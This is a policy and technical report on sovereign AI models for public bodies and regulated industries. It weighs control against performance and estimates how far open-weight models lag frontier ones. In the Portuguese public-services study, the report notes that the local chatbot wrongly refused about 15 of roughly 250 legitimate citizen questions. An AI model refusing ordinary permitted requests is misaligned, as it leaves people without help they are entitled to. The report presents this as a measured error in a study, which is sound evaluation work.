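# Is a sovereign AI model worth weaker performance? Capability and control for public bodies and regulated industries

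## What is a sovereign AI model, and what is traded for what?

A sovereign AI model is one that an organisation chooses because it can keep running the model without a foreign party's consent, either on its own machines or through a supplier that answers to its own country's law. Ministries, hospitals, banks and grid operators have the most interest in such models. Most of them could instead rent a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models available at a given date. Frontier models come from a handful of firms in the United States and China, and *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) puts the two countries' share of the computing power behind these models at about 90 per cent. Buyers elsewhere who want control usually have to accept a weaker model.

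The word "sovereign" has no settled meaning. Stanford HAI's essay *AI Sovereignty's Definitional Dilemma* (2026) separates a hard sense, in which every component is domestic, from a soft one, in which a state keeps some strategic control over what it depends on. Companies often mean only that they run the software themselves. The definition above is closer to the soft sense. Under it, a Swiss hospital that downloads a Chinese model and runs it on its own servers has a sovereign model, because nobody in China can switch it off. Some people would not call that model sovereign, for reasons discussed below.

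### Weights, training and inference

A language model is a large file of numbers, called weights, and a small amount of code that uses them. During training, the developer runs trillions of words through thousands of processors, adjusting the weights until the model predicts text well, and then trains it further to follow instructions. Inference is running the finished model to get answers. It happens every time somebody types a question and needs far less hardware than training.

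The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private. Customers send text to the developer's service, or to a licensed cloud company, and get text back. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) points out that the hidden system may include several models and extra processing before and after them, so a customer cannot tell exactly what produced an answer. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights and the code needed to run them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* stresses that such a release is irreversible, which is awkward for regulators but is the main attraction for buyers who fear being cut off.

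Developers who release a model's weights often still hold back the training data and parts of the method, so the buyer can run and adjust the model but not rebuild it.

Training a frontier model costs far more than running one. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a state's own inference capacity, enough for sensitive government work, would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. On the trend they cite, a single large frontier training run will cost more than a billion dollars by 2027, excluding failed experiments and staff. Almost all buyers can therefore afford control over inference but not over frontier training.

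### What lies beneath the model

A doctor dictates notes into an application, which calls a model. The model's weights sit on a cloud platform, the software that distributes work across many machines. Those machines are in a data centre and contain specialised chips, almost all of which are made in Taiwan. Control at one level can fail because of a weakness at a lower level, and *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) makes this central to its assessment method. *The Cost of Control* (2026), published by Scale AI, a vendor that sells to governments, notes that many advanced chips need driver updates, security patches and licence servers from abroad, even when they are housed domestically.

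The European Commission's scale for cloud services runs from SEAL-0 (no sovereignty) to SEAL-4 (no critical dependence outside the EU). A provider's overall level is the lowest level it reaches on any objective. The Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework Implementation guidance* says that SEAL-4 is not a relevant standard today because of chips and other hardware.

So if sovereignty means control of every layer, European buyers have no sovereign model to choose. That is a good reason to speak of partial sovereignty, as the Georgetown research centre CSET recommends. A weakest-link score also ignores how long a buyer would have to respond to losing a foreign supplier. If a chip supplier stopped selling, a hospital could keep using the chips it already had, perhaps for years, though with growing security problems. It would lose a rented model the same day the developer stopped serving it.

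### The options, from least control to most

The simplest option is to call a closed foreign model over the internet. The buyer pays by the amount of text, needs almost no hardware and can use new models soon after release, but it holds only a contract, not the model itself. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a guide for governments, warns that the data must leave the government's networks and that the vendor may change its prices, alter the system's performance or suspend the service without warning. Even in ordinary times, the big providers replace or retire model versions within months to about a year.

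A closed model may also run in a sovereign cloud, a service that keeps data, staff and operations under local law whoever made the technology. The label stretches a long way. Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026), in *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, sort the American companies' products into three tiers:

- The American company still owns and runs the cloud, and the customer gets technical safeguards, such as encryption keys that only the customer holds. Microsoft and Amazon promise to contest in court any order to suspend service in Europe. Meinhardt and colleagues read that, fairly, as an admission that American jurisdiction still reaches them.
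- A local operator runs the foreign technology. In France, S3NS, in which the Thales group has a majority, does this with Google's cloud.
- The system runs disconnected from the provider's global network, and sometimes from the internet, mostly for defence and critical infrastructure.

The buyer does not come to own the weights in any of these. Using a model through an ordinary cloud company also does not protect a customer from an order against the developer. When a US directive led Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide in June 2026, customers who used them through the major cloud platforms lost access at the same time.

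The next option is a foreign open-weight model that the buyer self-hosts, meaning the buyer runs it on hardware it owns or controls. Because the buyer has the model file, prompts stay on that hardware, the model changes only when the buyer changes it, and staff can train it further on local material. The buyer also has to run the model itself. Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter Chinese model from July 2026, is free to download, but its developer recommends at least 64 linked accelerators (the chips that do the computing) to serve it.

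Whether this counts as "sovereign" is disputed. Chatham House, the London policy institute, says that relying on foreign open models is significantly better for middle powers than relying on foreign proprietary ones, but may still be a dependence. *Project Greenhouse* (2026), a report on an effort to build a fully open search agent, makes the stronger argument that open weights leave important upstream dependencies unresolved. The buyer did not choose the training data and has no say over whether there will be a next version. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on adapting open models, argues that each new generation can start from the buyer's own last version, so the original dependence matters less over time. That works only for an institution with the engineers to do it. The objection still fully applies to a buyer who only hosts the model, although it concerns the model's future and does not affect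 the copy the buyer already has.

A domestic company's model adds a supplier that can be held responsible in local courts, repair faults and build the next version. France and Germany are pursuing this with the French developer Mistral and the German software company SAP, using European data centres and a supervisory board of European nationals. Before signing, a buyer needs to check what the model depends on and who may later own the supplier. Meinhardt and colleagues found that most localised models adapt American open-weight ones and that every smaller supplier they reviewed had notable foreign dependencies. Ownership can also move abroad, as with the Canadian firm Cohere's takeover of the German developer Aleph Alpha, which is under way. A domestic supplier offers more control over how the model develops than a Chinese model that a hospital downloads and runs on its own servers, but may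 offer less control over keeping the model running if it keeps its weights closed.

The far end of the range is a model that the state trains, usually through public research institutes, choosing the data, languages, rules of behaviour and timetable. Such a model can be trained from scratch or built by further training an existing one. Switzerland trained Apertus from scratch, and its 70-billion-parameter version took about six million processor-hours. Singapore's government-funded SEA-LION programme built its own 70-billion-parameter model by further training Meta's Llama. That took roughly 76,000 processor-hours by the figures in Lu and colleagues' survey, about one eightieth as many, and Singapore still holds the finished weights.

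A buyer can choose different options for different tasks. Lu and colleagues expect governments to rent commercial models for routine work and keep tighter control for sensitive or critical tasks.

### Three aims that pull apart

People who ask for sovereignty may want supplier independence, the ability to replace a vendor without losing the service. They may want data control, a say in who can read the data the organisation gives the model. Or they may want political resilience, so that the service keeps running during a dispute with the supplier's government. An option that provides one of these may not provide the others.

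A ministry that contracts with two American developers and writes its software to work with either has supplier independence, because it can move to the other if one doubles its price. But a US government order could cut off its access to both. For this reason, Woodward and Rogoyski advise having suppliers in different producer countries, plus an open-weight model on local machines.

A locally operated cloud built on foreign technology can give control over data without much resilience. The Commission calls its SEAL-2 level "data sovereignty" and requires full control of the customer's data, including encryption. If access to the underlying technology is cut off, a service at this level keeps running but receives no more updates or security patches, so it becomes less safe over time.

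The reverse case is a bank that sends its daily work to a closed foreign model and keeps a fallback model that staff have installed and tested on its own servers. If the bank loses access to the foreign model, it can carry on with the fallback, but every prompt it sent before then has already gone abroad.

| Option | Can the buyer change supplier? | Who can reach the data? | What happens if the supplier's government cuts access? |
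|---|---|---|---|
| Closed foreign model, over the internet | Yes, if its software works with several models | The supplier, and authorities with power over it | Service stops at once |
| Closed foreign model, sovereign cloud | With difficulty: cloud and model are both tied in | Depends on who runs the cloud | May stop; a disconnected copy may run on without updates |
| Foreign open-weight model, self-hosted | Yes | The buyer | The copy runs on; new versions may not come |
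| Domestic company's model | Depends on whether the company hands over the weights | The buyer or the company, under domestic law | Runs on, unless it sits on a foreign cloud |
| State-trained model | No outside model supplier to change | The state body that runs it | Runs on while the hardware lasts |

The aims can also conflict. A rule that all data must stay in one country strengthens legal control but exposes all the data to a single disaster. Scale AI cites the fire that destroyed a data centre of the French company OVHcloud in 2021 and the Russian missile strikes on Ukrainian data centres that began in 2022.

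### What the buyer gives up

The performance penalty is the value that a buyer loses by using the sovereign model instead of the best model it could otherwise use for the same task:

penalty = value with the best usable alternative − value with the sovereign model

"Could otherwise use" covers only lawful options. If the law forbids a hospital to send records to a foreign service, the alternative is the best model the hospital may lawfully use, or a member of staff working without a model, however capable the foreign service is.

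People state the penalty in three easily confused ways. The most common is points on a test, such as 98 per cent of questions right against 95. Points are easy to collect and allow many models to be compared, but their practical meaning depends on the work. Suppose a job has twenty steps, the models succeed at each step 98 and 95 per cent of the time, and one slip ruins the job. The first model finishes 67 per cent of jobs (0.98 to the twentieth power) and the second 36 per cent, so a gap of three points on each step becomes a gap of 31 points on the whole job. British and American government testers saw a similar pattern when they ran models on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 got 17 steps into a 32-step attack on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models, but it finished the attack once in ten tries, while the strongest models finished six or seven times.

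Lag is the number of months since a frontier model first reached the level that a given model has now. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses this measure when it places advanced open-weight models only several months behind closed ones. A buyer can use lag to see roughly which past frontier model the given model matches, but lag does not measure how much the buyer loses by being behind. A six-month lag is a larger loss when progress is fast than when it is slow, and it may be no loss at all if last year's models already did the task well.

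A buyer ultimately needs to know the value lost on its own task, in hours, money, errors or harm to patients. If a benefits office drafts 1,000 letters a day, the same drop in accuracy from 98 to 95 per cent raises the number of wrong letters from 20 to 50. If each extra one takes half an hour to correct, the office loses 15 hours of staff time a day, which it can weigh against the harm from losing its model for a month. If a wrong letter stops somebody's rent payment, the office also has to count the harm to that person. This figure is the hardest of the three to get because it isn't on any public leaderboard.

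### Why public bodies and regulated firms feel it more

A hospital or payments system that loses its AI model for a week may not be free to stop work or switch to whatever other model is available, whereas a design studio could switch with only some inconvenience. In *Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, a paper for the Tony Blair Institute, Song, Tsukioka and colleagues (2026) are sceptical of sovereign AI in general, but they name health care and national security as services for which governments need a credible fallback. Ordinary continuity plans cover a supplier that breaks down or goes bankrupt. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, they had not allowed for a working, solvent supplier that cannot fix the problem because its government has ordered it to stop.

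These organisations also hold tax files, medical records and account histories that people had little choice about handing over, and the law increasingly limits where such data may go. The Cloud and AI Development Act, which the European Commission proposed in June 2026, would set four assurance levels for public-sector cloud services, separate from the SEAL scale. According to Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026), a law firm's analysis, nearly every provider would have to meet the first level, which includes keeping infrastructure and customer data in the EU. The third would require European ownership and control, with an exception for approved countries, and the fourth would remove the exception. Risk assessments would decide which services in fields such as energy, health care and policing need the higher levels. The Commission could later require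 similar assessments from private firms in certain sectors. The law may therefore rule out the first option on the list for some buyers, regardless of how the models compare.

The same buyers also have more to lose from a weak model. In the foreword to the paper by Song and colleagues, former British prime minister Tony Blair argues that failing to use the best systems is among the greatest threats to sovereignty. A state that cannot use them, he says, will be worse at defending itself and delivering public services, and will come to depend on states that can.

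## How far do controllable models trail the frontier on general tests?

On general tests in 2026, the best open-weight models did about as well as the best closed models had done three to six months earlier. On tests whose questions are not public, the lag was about eight to ten months. These leading open-weight models are Chinese. Models from Europe or the United States are further behind, and those from public institutes are probably further behind still. All these estimates depend on the method used, and reasonable choices of method can double the lag.

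### From test scores to months

No single test can track the gap for long, because developers improve their models until nearly all of them pass and their scores no longer differ much. Comparing a model from 2024 with one from 2026 therefore requires combining many tests into one scale. The research organisation Epoch AI does this in its Capabilities Index (ECI) using item response theory, a statistical method that treats each score as the result of both the model's ability and the test's difficulty.

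A pseudonymous blogger, scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, gives a clear account of the method. Each model gets one number, its capability. Each test gets two. Its difficulty is the capability at which a model would score 50 per cent, and its slope is how steeply scores rise around that point. In symbols:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

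A program then looks for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the recorded scores. A model can have a place on the scale without a score on every test.

Suppose two models have capabilities of 150 and 158, and a test has a slope of 0.1. If the test's difficulty is 150, the formula predicts scores of 50 and 69 per cent. For an old, easy test with the same slope and a difficulty of 120, it predicts 95 and 98 per cent. The same eight-point difference in capability produces a gap of 19 percentage points on the first test and only three on the second. Buyers who compare models on tests that are easy for all of them will therefore tend to underrate the difference in capability.

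Once every model is on the scale, an open model's lag is the time between its release and that of a closed model with the same score. In Epoch's table from May 2026, the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.6, released that April, scored 151.6. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 150.0, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, scored 153.5. Kimi K2.6 therefore lags by five months when compared with Gemini 3 Pro and by more than eight when compared with GPT-5. Scores jump from one release to the next, so there is rarely a closed model with exactly the same score, and the analyst has to choose the closest model above, the closest one below or a smooth line through all of them.

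These figures, like nearly all published lags, are backward-looking. A buyer signing a three-year contract may care more about how long an open model will take to match what the buyer could rent today, but that requires a forecast, which is usually less certain.

### Three months, four months or six

Epoch AI found in October 2025 that open-weight models had lagged the frontier by an average of three months since January 2023. It put the average at four months, or 8 points on the index, for 1 January to 28 May 2026.

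For each day of the later period, Epoch took the best open-weight model then available and looked for the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. To judge significance, Epoch recalculated the index many times on random resamplings of the test scores, and counted the open model as caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of them. Under a stricter test, which required the open model's best estimate to be higher than the closed model's, the lag rose to six months.

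Measured in points, the gap is similar. Epoch compares the 8-point difference (range 7 to 11) to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. Four months is therefore at the low end of the range that Epoch's data support, and six months is a better single figure for buyers to take from the study.

The 7-point gap in October and the 8-point gap in May are not directly comparable, because Epoch refitted the index with newer results in between. OpenAI's o3 was about six points below GPT-5 in the October table but less than three points below it in the May table, although neither model had changed.

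Later estimates are similar. In July 2026, scaling01 used early test results for Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, to calculate an ECI of about 155.5, which put the model 4.4 to 5.3 months behind the American frontier, or 6.1 months if one compares trend lines. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent figure, based on how long open-weight models took to reach earlier frontier scores. Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on 3 December 2026.

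In *Prediction*, a June 2026 post on the blog of the AI company Doubleword, Dborin (2026) extended the trend on one popular index and found that controllable models' lag behind the frontier would reach zero on 3 December. Dborin didn't really believe this forecast. Repeating the exercise on 18 separate tests gave an average lag of just under five months, which was barely changing over time.

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, makes a more serious case that they are. It divides the history of language models into three eras and uses different tests for each, because tests from one era no longer distinguish between models in the next. The researchers ran most of the tests themselves. In the reasoning era, which began in September 2024, an open model took 8.5 months to match the closed model that started the era.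 In the current era of agents (models that carry out long tasks using software tools), Kimi K2.6 passed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, passed GPT-5.2 after six months. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time open models take to catch up halves with each era.

The study covers only three eras, and the last halving fits better with a lag of 4.8 months than with six. It also measures how long it took to match the first strong model of each era, and by then closed developers had released better ones. The study does show that a new kind of ability no longer stays exclusive to closed models for long, but that is compatible with the steady lag of several months that most of the other figures show.

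### Why private tests show a wider gap

The measured gap between open and closed models depends more on whether the tests are public or private than on any other choice in the analysis. Anyone can download the questions of a public test, while the organiser of a private test withholds the questions or the answers. In spring 2026, the best open models performed like the best closed models from four to six months earlier on nine public tests, and like those from eight to ten months earlier on eight private tests.

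Those figures are based on score thresholds for each test, usually one for every five percentage points. The lag is the time from when a closed model first crosses a threshold to when an open model crosses the same one. For instance, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024, and China's DeepSeek R1 crossed the same ones in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. The two estimates use about 110 such crossings. On both kinds of test, the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek R1 and has grown since.

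The obvious explanation is that developers of open models prepare for public tests. They can do this without cheating. Cloutier and colleagues point out that developers can build practice exercises that closely resemble the tasks in a public test and train on those. The score then rises faster than the ability the test was meant to measure. Test questions can also end up in training data by accident. Closed developers face the same temptation, but they can learn what works from the complaints of more paying customers, and may have less to gain from a leaderboard.

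The private figure may also be too large for other reasons. The three tests of pure reasoning in that comparison were all private, so part of the difference may come from the subject rather than from the tests being private. People who run private tests tend to protect their questions by using other hosting companies instead of the Chinese developers' own services. Those hosts sometimes set a model up badly, which lowers its score. OpenAI had some access to the material behind one of the private tests, a set of hard mathematics problems, which could have raised the closed models' scores.

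A bad hosting set-up makes a model's test results inaccurate, and it can also affect buyers directly. A hospital that hosts the model itself can make the same mistakes as a hosting company, and its staff will then work with the degraded version.

Better evidence came in the autumn, when the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the Intelligence Index, which many buyers consult. The index is a weighted average of several tests. In September, the company began giving more weight to private tests "to prevent gaming". Version 5 followed on 27 October, with 60 per cent of its weight on tests with private questions or withheld answers. The best open-weight model was 12 points behind the leader in version 5, up from 3 points in the previous version.

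Artificial Analysis changed several of the subjects at the same time, so secrecy can't explain the whole jump. Judging by the individual results, both seem to have contributed. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 67 per cent on a test of command-line work, the highest of any model, including closed ones. But it scored 37 per cent on expert questions from many academic fields, against 68 for Claude Opus 5.5, and 34 per cent on scientific research tasks, against 63 for the leader, GPT-6 Astra.

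Moonshot had not yet released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on that date. The best models that a buyer could download, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored 32, which was 26 points below Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and also below Anthropic's small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, at 36. Raschka's December count includes Kimi K3.1 Pro among open-weight models, but a buyer should confirm that the weights can be downloaded before relying on the smaller gap.

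The choice of index can matter as much as secrecy. In July, scaling01 put Kimi K3 about a month and a half behind the frontier on the Artificial Analysis index of the time and about five months behind on Epoch's. The Artificial Analysis index then gave heavy weight to agent tasks and short programming tasks, at which Kimi K3 was strong, while Epoch's includes research mathematics, at which it was not. scaling01 prefers Epoch's index for measuring general ability and describes the other as a measure of everyday usefulness. A benefits office might reasonably want everyday usefulness, though Artificial Analysis warns that its index may not apply directly to every use.

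The private figure is more reliable than the public one for a buyer, whose own files are in effect a private test that no developer has practised on. For the best Chinese models, a cautious buyer should therefore plan on a lag of six to ten months and treat three or four as the optimistic case. Some results on narrower tests are similar. Epoch AI's page of collected findings, *Open-weight models*, reports that the lag in autumn 2026 was about seven months on a test of spatial reasoning and six to seven on cyber tests.

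### Models that nobody outside can use

All of these lags are measured from the day a closed model becomes public, but its developer had it earlier. If the developer had the model for two months before release, a rival that matches it five months after release is seven months behind the developer. The leading developers may also hold stronger models that they have not released, which Epoch AI lists among the reasons its estimate may be too low. So even if every test score is right, a lag measured from public release is a lower bound on how far a model trails what the leading laboratories can do.

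Claude Mythos Preview shows the size of the effect. Anthropic's staff could use it from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it and opened it to a limited set of partners. scaling01 estimates the model's ECI at about 161, using Anthropic's published scale. In July, Kimi K3 was still more than five points below that. If the trend at the time continued, Chinese models would reach 161 in March 2027, eleven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

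Cloutier and colleagues reply that such delays are not new. OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, 218 days after it finished training the model. This is a good answer to the claim that unreleased models explain why the gap has recently seemed to narrow, but it doesn't reduce the gap between controllable models and unreleased ones.

The hidden distance has limited relevance to a purchasing decision, though, because the performance penalty counts only models that the buyer could use. A model that its developer has not released adds nothing to a hospital's penalty. When the developer releases it, the penalty can jump, even though the hospital's own model works as well as before.

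### Why the same lag can cost more each year

Months and points are linked by the speed of progress:

gap in points = lag in months × points gained per month

scaling01's trend lines show how much this can matter. OpenAI's models had been gaining about 14 ECI points a year and Anthropic's about 25, or 18 if one leaves out Mythos Preview. At 14 points a year, a four-month lag is a gap of just under 5 points. At 25 it is more than 8. On a test where the open model succeeds half the time, with the slope of 0.1 used above, the closed model would succeed 62 per cent of the time in the slower case and 70 per cent in the faster one.

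An open-weight developer can stay the same number of months behind the frontier while the performance its customers give up keeps growing. A contract that requires a ministry's model to stay within six months of the frontier therefore guarantees little about performance. A minimum success rate on the ministry's own tasks would be a more consistent requirement over time.

### The gap without Chinese models

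The figures so far apply to buyers who will accept model weights from any country. Many public bodies will not accept Chinese weights, for reasons covered in the later discussion of dependence. The best open-weight model they can use is weaker, so they need a separate estimate of the gap to the frontier.

The strongest European candidate is Large 4, a model with about a trillion parameters that the French company Mistral trained from scratch in its own European data centres. Mistral opened a preview on 6 October 2026 and released the weights on 29 October. Nolan (2026), in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*, reports that Mistral ranks it above every other Western open model and hopes to sell it to companies that fear being cut off from closed ones.

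Large 4 also shows how comparing scores from different versions of an index can mislead. Downing (2026) reported on 9 October, in *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*, that the model's preview scored 38 on the Artificial Analysis index, behind open models from four Chinese companies. Version 5 of the index, which has harder tests, came out less than three weeks later, and Artificial Analysis' *Mistral* results page now lists the same preview at 25. Comparing the old 38 with the new score of 32 for China's GLM-5.3 would wrongly suggest that the European model was ahead.

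The finished Large 4 scores 26, about 6 points behind the best downloadable Chinese model in October and about 32 behind Claude Opus 5.5. Its score was measured on version 5.0.1, a small revision of version 5, so comparisons with the October results are close but not exact. In a November review, *Le Chonk on the Scales*, Maier (2026) places it tenth among the 23 models in one comparison and notes that Mistral's claim to beat open models from the United States and Europe leaves out the strongest ones.

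Converting Large 4's score of 26 into a lag would require scores on the same version for closed models from the past year or two. Even without those scores, Large 4 must be at least as far behind as GLM-5.3, because it scores lower on the same scale.

On programming, the European buyer gives up much less. Mistral reports that Large 4 scored 19.7 per cent on FrontierCode 2.0, a private test graded on whether a software project's maintainer would accept the model's change. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the best Chinese model in Mistral's comparison, scored 19.3. The test has 132 tasks, so Large 4's lead is about half a task, and Mistral's claim to have the best open-weight model for coding is weaker than it sounds. Tying with the best Chinese weights on a private test is still a strong result. Artificial Analysis ran the same test with its own software and a version of the DeepSeek model labelled 1017,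 and recorded 28 per cent for that model and 46 for Claude Opus 5.5. The leading closed model is therefore still far ahead, and scores on the same test are hard to compare when different people run it.

Europe's position also rests on very few releases. On version 5.0.1, Mistral's next-best models after the Large 4 family are Medium 3.5, which scores 5, and Small 4, which scores 4. Before October, the best Mistral model a European buyer could get scored more than 25 points below the best Chinese weights of that month. One release closed most of that gap, but much of it could return if the next model is delayed. Older data suggest that a long lag is normal. Epoch AI's October 2025 table puts Mistral Medium 3, released in May 2025, at about the level of o1-preview, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. Medium 3 was also a closed model, so buyers could not download its weights.

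Agencies can also use American open-weight models, which are domestic for an American agency. Raschka puts Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December, almost twice the lag of Kimi K3.1 Pro. A British or Dutch agency that trusts American models but rules out Chinese ones would therefore be about six months behind, with nearly three of those months due to excluding Chinese models.

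Publicly funded models are much further behind, though the evidence for them is thinner. Switzerland's Apertus came out in September 2025. Training its 70-billion-parameter version took six million processor-hours, or roughly 6 × 10²⁴ calculations if each chip sustained 300 trillion a second. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, from July 2024, is the same size and took about 8 × 10²⁴ calculations to train, by Epoch's estimate. The Llama model scored 125.7 in Epoch's October 2025 table, just below Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus of March 2024 and more than 20 points below GPT-5. If Apertus performs like a model of its size and training compute, it was about a year and a half behind the frontier when it came out.

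That estimate is based on inputs, which are an unreliable guide. By Epoch's figures, Moonshot also used about 6 × 10²⁴ calculations to train Kimi K2.5, and in January 2026 that model was close to the level of GPT-5. So about as much computing power as the Swiss project used was enough to train a model near the frontier, and the difference between the two models lies more in methods, data and staff. Singapore's SEA-LION probably gets most of its general ability from the Llama model it is built on, though it may improve on Llama in South-East Asian languages.

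A buyer considering Kolibri, from the German developer Aleph Alpha, should ask for a score on the current version of an index, measured by someone other than Aleph Alpha. The company's own comparison with rivals it chose is not enough, because it cannot be placed on the same scale as the figures above.

The lags for the best open-weight models apply only to buyers who can run the largest ones, and few hospitals own enough accelerators to serve Kimi K3. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics processor matched the frontier within a year. For a small organisation with one modest server, a lag of up to a year is a fairer starting point than four months.

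Scores in the table are from version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index unless marked otherwise. The lags come from separate studies with different methods, so small differences between lags mean little.

| Option | Best example | Score and date | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed frontier model | Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 (27 October 2026) | None | Artificial Analysis |
| Chinese open-weight model, weights not yet out on 27 October | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 (27 October 2026) | 93 days (3 December 2026) | Artificial Analysis; Raschka |
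| Chinese open-weight model, weights released | GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32 (27 October 2026) | 6–7 months for GLM-5.3, on cyber tests only (October 2026) | Artificial Analysis; Epoch AI |
| American open-weight model | Amazon Ergo | Lag only | 177 days (3 December 2026) | Raschka |
| European open-weight model | Mistral Large 4 | 26 (version 5.0.1, November 2026) | At least that of GLM-5.3 | Artificial Analysis |
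| Model for a consumer graphics processor | Varies | Lag only | Up to a year (August 2025) | Epoch AI |
| State-trained model | Apertus 70B | Roughly 126 on Epoch's October 2025 scale, where GPT-5 has up to 150 (estimate) | About 18 months at release in September 2025 (estimate) | Inferred from Epoch AI's score for Llama 3.1 70B |

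## How much of the gap shows up in real work?

The performance a buyer gives up by choosing a controllable model depends more on the job than on the model's general ranking. In a test by researchers in Lisbon, a model running on local machines answered questions about Portuguese public services as well as the government's commercial chatbot did. In law and tax, the best open-weight models of summer 2026 scored within about a point of a leading closed model. On long jobs that a model carries out alone, results range from no loss to a success rate about a fifth as high.

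### Answering questions from official pages

Portugal's government portal, gov.pt, describes more than 2,300 public services. Since January 2025, a chatbot supplied by a large technology company has answered citizens' questions about them. *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable* (Branco, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) compares that chatbot with one that the researchers, at the University of Lisbon, built to run entirely on local hardware. The state agency that runs the portal cooperated with them.

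Both systems use retrieval, in which software searches the portal for relevant pages and passes them to the model with the question. In the Lisbon system, the model first looks at up to ten page titles and decides whether the question concerns public services. If so, the software fetches up to three pages and the model writes an answer from them. Otherwise, the model asks the user to rephrase. The best version uses Gervásio 70B, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B with further training on Portuguese text. The team compressed it to run in about 48 gigabytes of graphics memory, within reach of consumer-grade cards.

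The researchers picked 125 passages from the portal and, for each, wrote a question it answers, such as where to report an archaeological find. They added 21 questions that the chatbot should decline, including one about claiming back the cost of a tarot reading. They also wrote a second version of every question, set in a brief story, which brought the total to 292. Another model compared each answer with the expected one and scored the similarity from 0 to 5.

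| System | Plain questions | Wordy questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gervásio 70B with retrieval | 4.14 | 3.97 |
| Government chatbot | 4.02 | 4.01 |
| Gervásio 70B without retrieval | 3.53 | 3.55 |
| Llama 3.3 70B without retrieval | 3.29 | 3.45 |
| Gervásio 8B with retrieval | 2.84 | 2.70 |
| Gervásio 8B without retrieval | 2.56 | 2.48 |

The two leading systems are level. Retrieval added 0.4 to 0.6 points to the larger Gervásio model, while the extra training on Portuguese had added only 0.1 to 0.2. But the small model still scored below 3 with retrieval. A model apparently needs a certain level of ability to use the pages it gets, and above that level the pages account for most of the improvement. Branco and colleagues did not run Llama with retrieval, so the Portuguese training may make no difference once the model has the right page.

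The scoring has two weaknesses. The judge was Llama 3.3 70B, the model Gervásio 70B is based on, and it might give higher marks to answers that resemble its own. Any such effect was probably small, because on plain questions the judge gave Llama's answers about the same marks as those of two smaller models from Mistral and Alibaba. The more serious weakness is that the judge scored similarity to the official text rather than accuracy, and an answer with one wrong deadline can read almost exactly like that text.

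The study also does not measure the gap to a frontier model. Branco and colleagues collected the government chatbot's answers in October 2025, and the only technical detail they had was that it used retrieval. A frontier model given the same pages might have scored higher, since both systems were almost a full point short of the maximum. But the study supports the claim that Portugal could have replaced the service it had bought without giving citizens noticeably worse answers.

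The local system's typical mistake was to refuse legitimate questions. It rejected about 15 of roughly 250 as outside its field. Branco and colleagues give no comparable figure for the government's chatbot. Of 61 questions that a public chatbot should refuse, such as a request to diagnose depression, the local system answered one and the government's chatbot answered none.

Citizens might notice the waiting time more. On a machine with ten professional graphics cards and 100 people asking at once, the 70-billion-parameter model typically took 23 seconds to produce 100 tokens (word fragments), roughly one short paragraph. With 500 people, it took a minute. The 8-billion-parameter model took about 1 second with 100 people and 9 seconds with 500, but its answers were much worse. An agency could shorten the wait by buying more machines, so this part of the penalty is a hardware cost.

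### Law, tax and smaller languages

Legal and tax work requires more judgement. The fullest comparison comes from Thomson Reuters, which sells research tools to lawyers and accountants and so has a commercial interest in the results. The company further trained Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.5-397B, with a focus on law, tax and journalism, to produce Thomson-1.0-Large. *Thomson*, its August 2026 paper, compares this model with the original Qwen model and several rivals. All the models ran in the same software with the same prompts. Scores are percentages.

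| Test | Qwen3.5-397B (starting point) | Thomson-1.0-Large | GLM-5.2 (open) | Kimi K3 (open) | Claude Opus 4.8 (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law, average | 73.3 | 78.4 | 78.1 | 76.1 | 78.3 |
| Harvey Legal Agent Benchmark | 70.6 | 85.7 | 84.6 | 83.7 | 86.9 |
| Tax, average | 81.9 | 85.1 | 84.6 | 86.7 | 86.3 |
| Languages | 77.6 | 78.4 | 81.7 | 84.9 | 83.2 |
| Programming | 43.9 | 39.9 | 56.0 | 66.8 | 57.4 |
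| Political neutrality | 51.5 | 97.3 | 91.0 | 33.5 | 82.8 |

Further training added five points to the model's average legal score and 15 to its score for legal work done by an agent. That brought it level with Claude Opus 4.8. The final training run cost under $450,000, but the whole programme cost about $40 million, most of it for research and engineering that the company can reuse.

GLM-5.2 weakens the case for adapting a model. It came out in June 2026 and scored only 0.3 points below Thomson-1.0-Large in law, though nobody had adapted it for Thomson Reuters' tests. An institution that had waited for the next general open-weight release would have got nearly all of the improvement without paying for retraining. But Thomson-1.0-Large needs less memory, because it has 397 billion parameters to GLM-5.2's 744 billion. Thomson Reuters also retrained a 35-billion-parameter model, which rose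 from 72.7 to 75.2 in law, three points below Claude Opus 4.8. A small law office or court could host a model of that size much more easily than either of the large ones.

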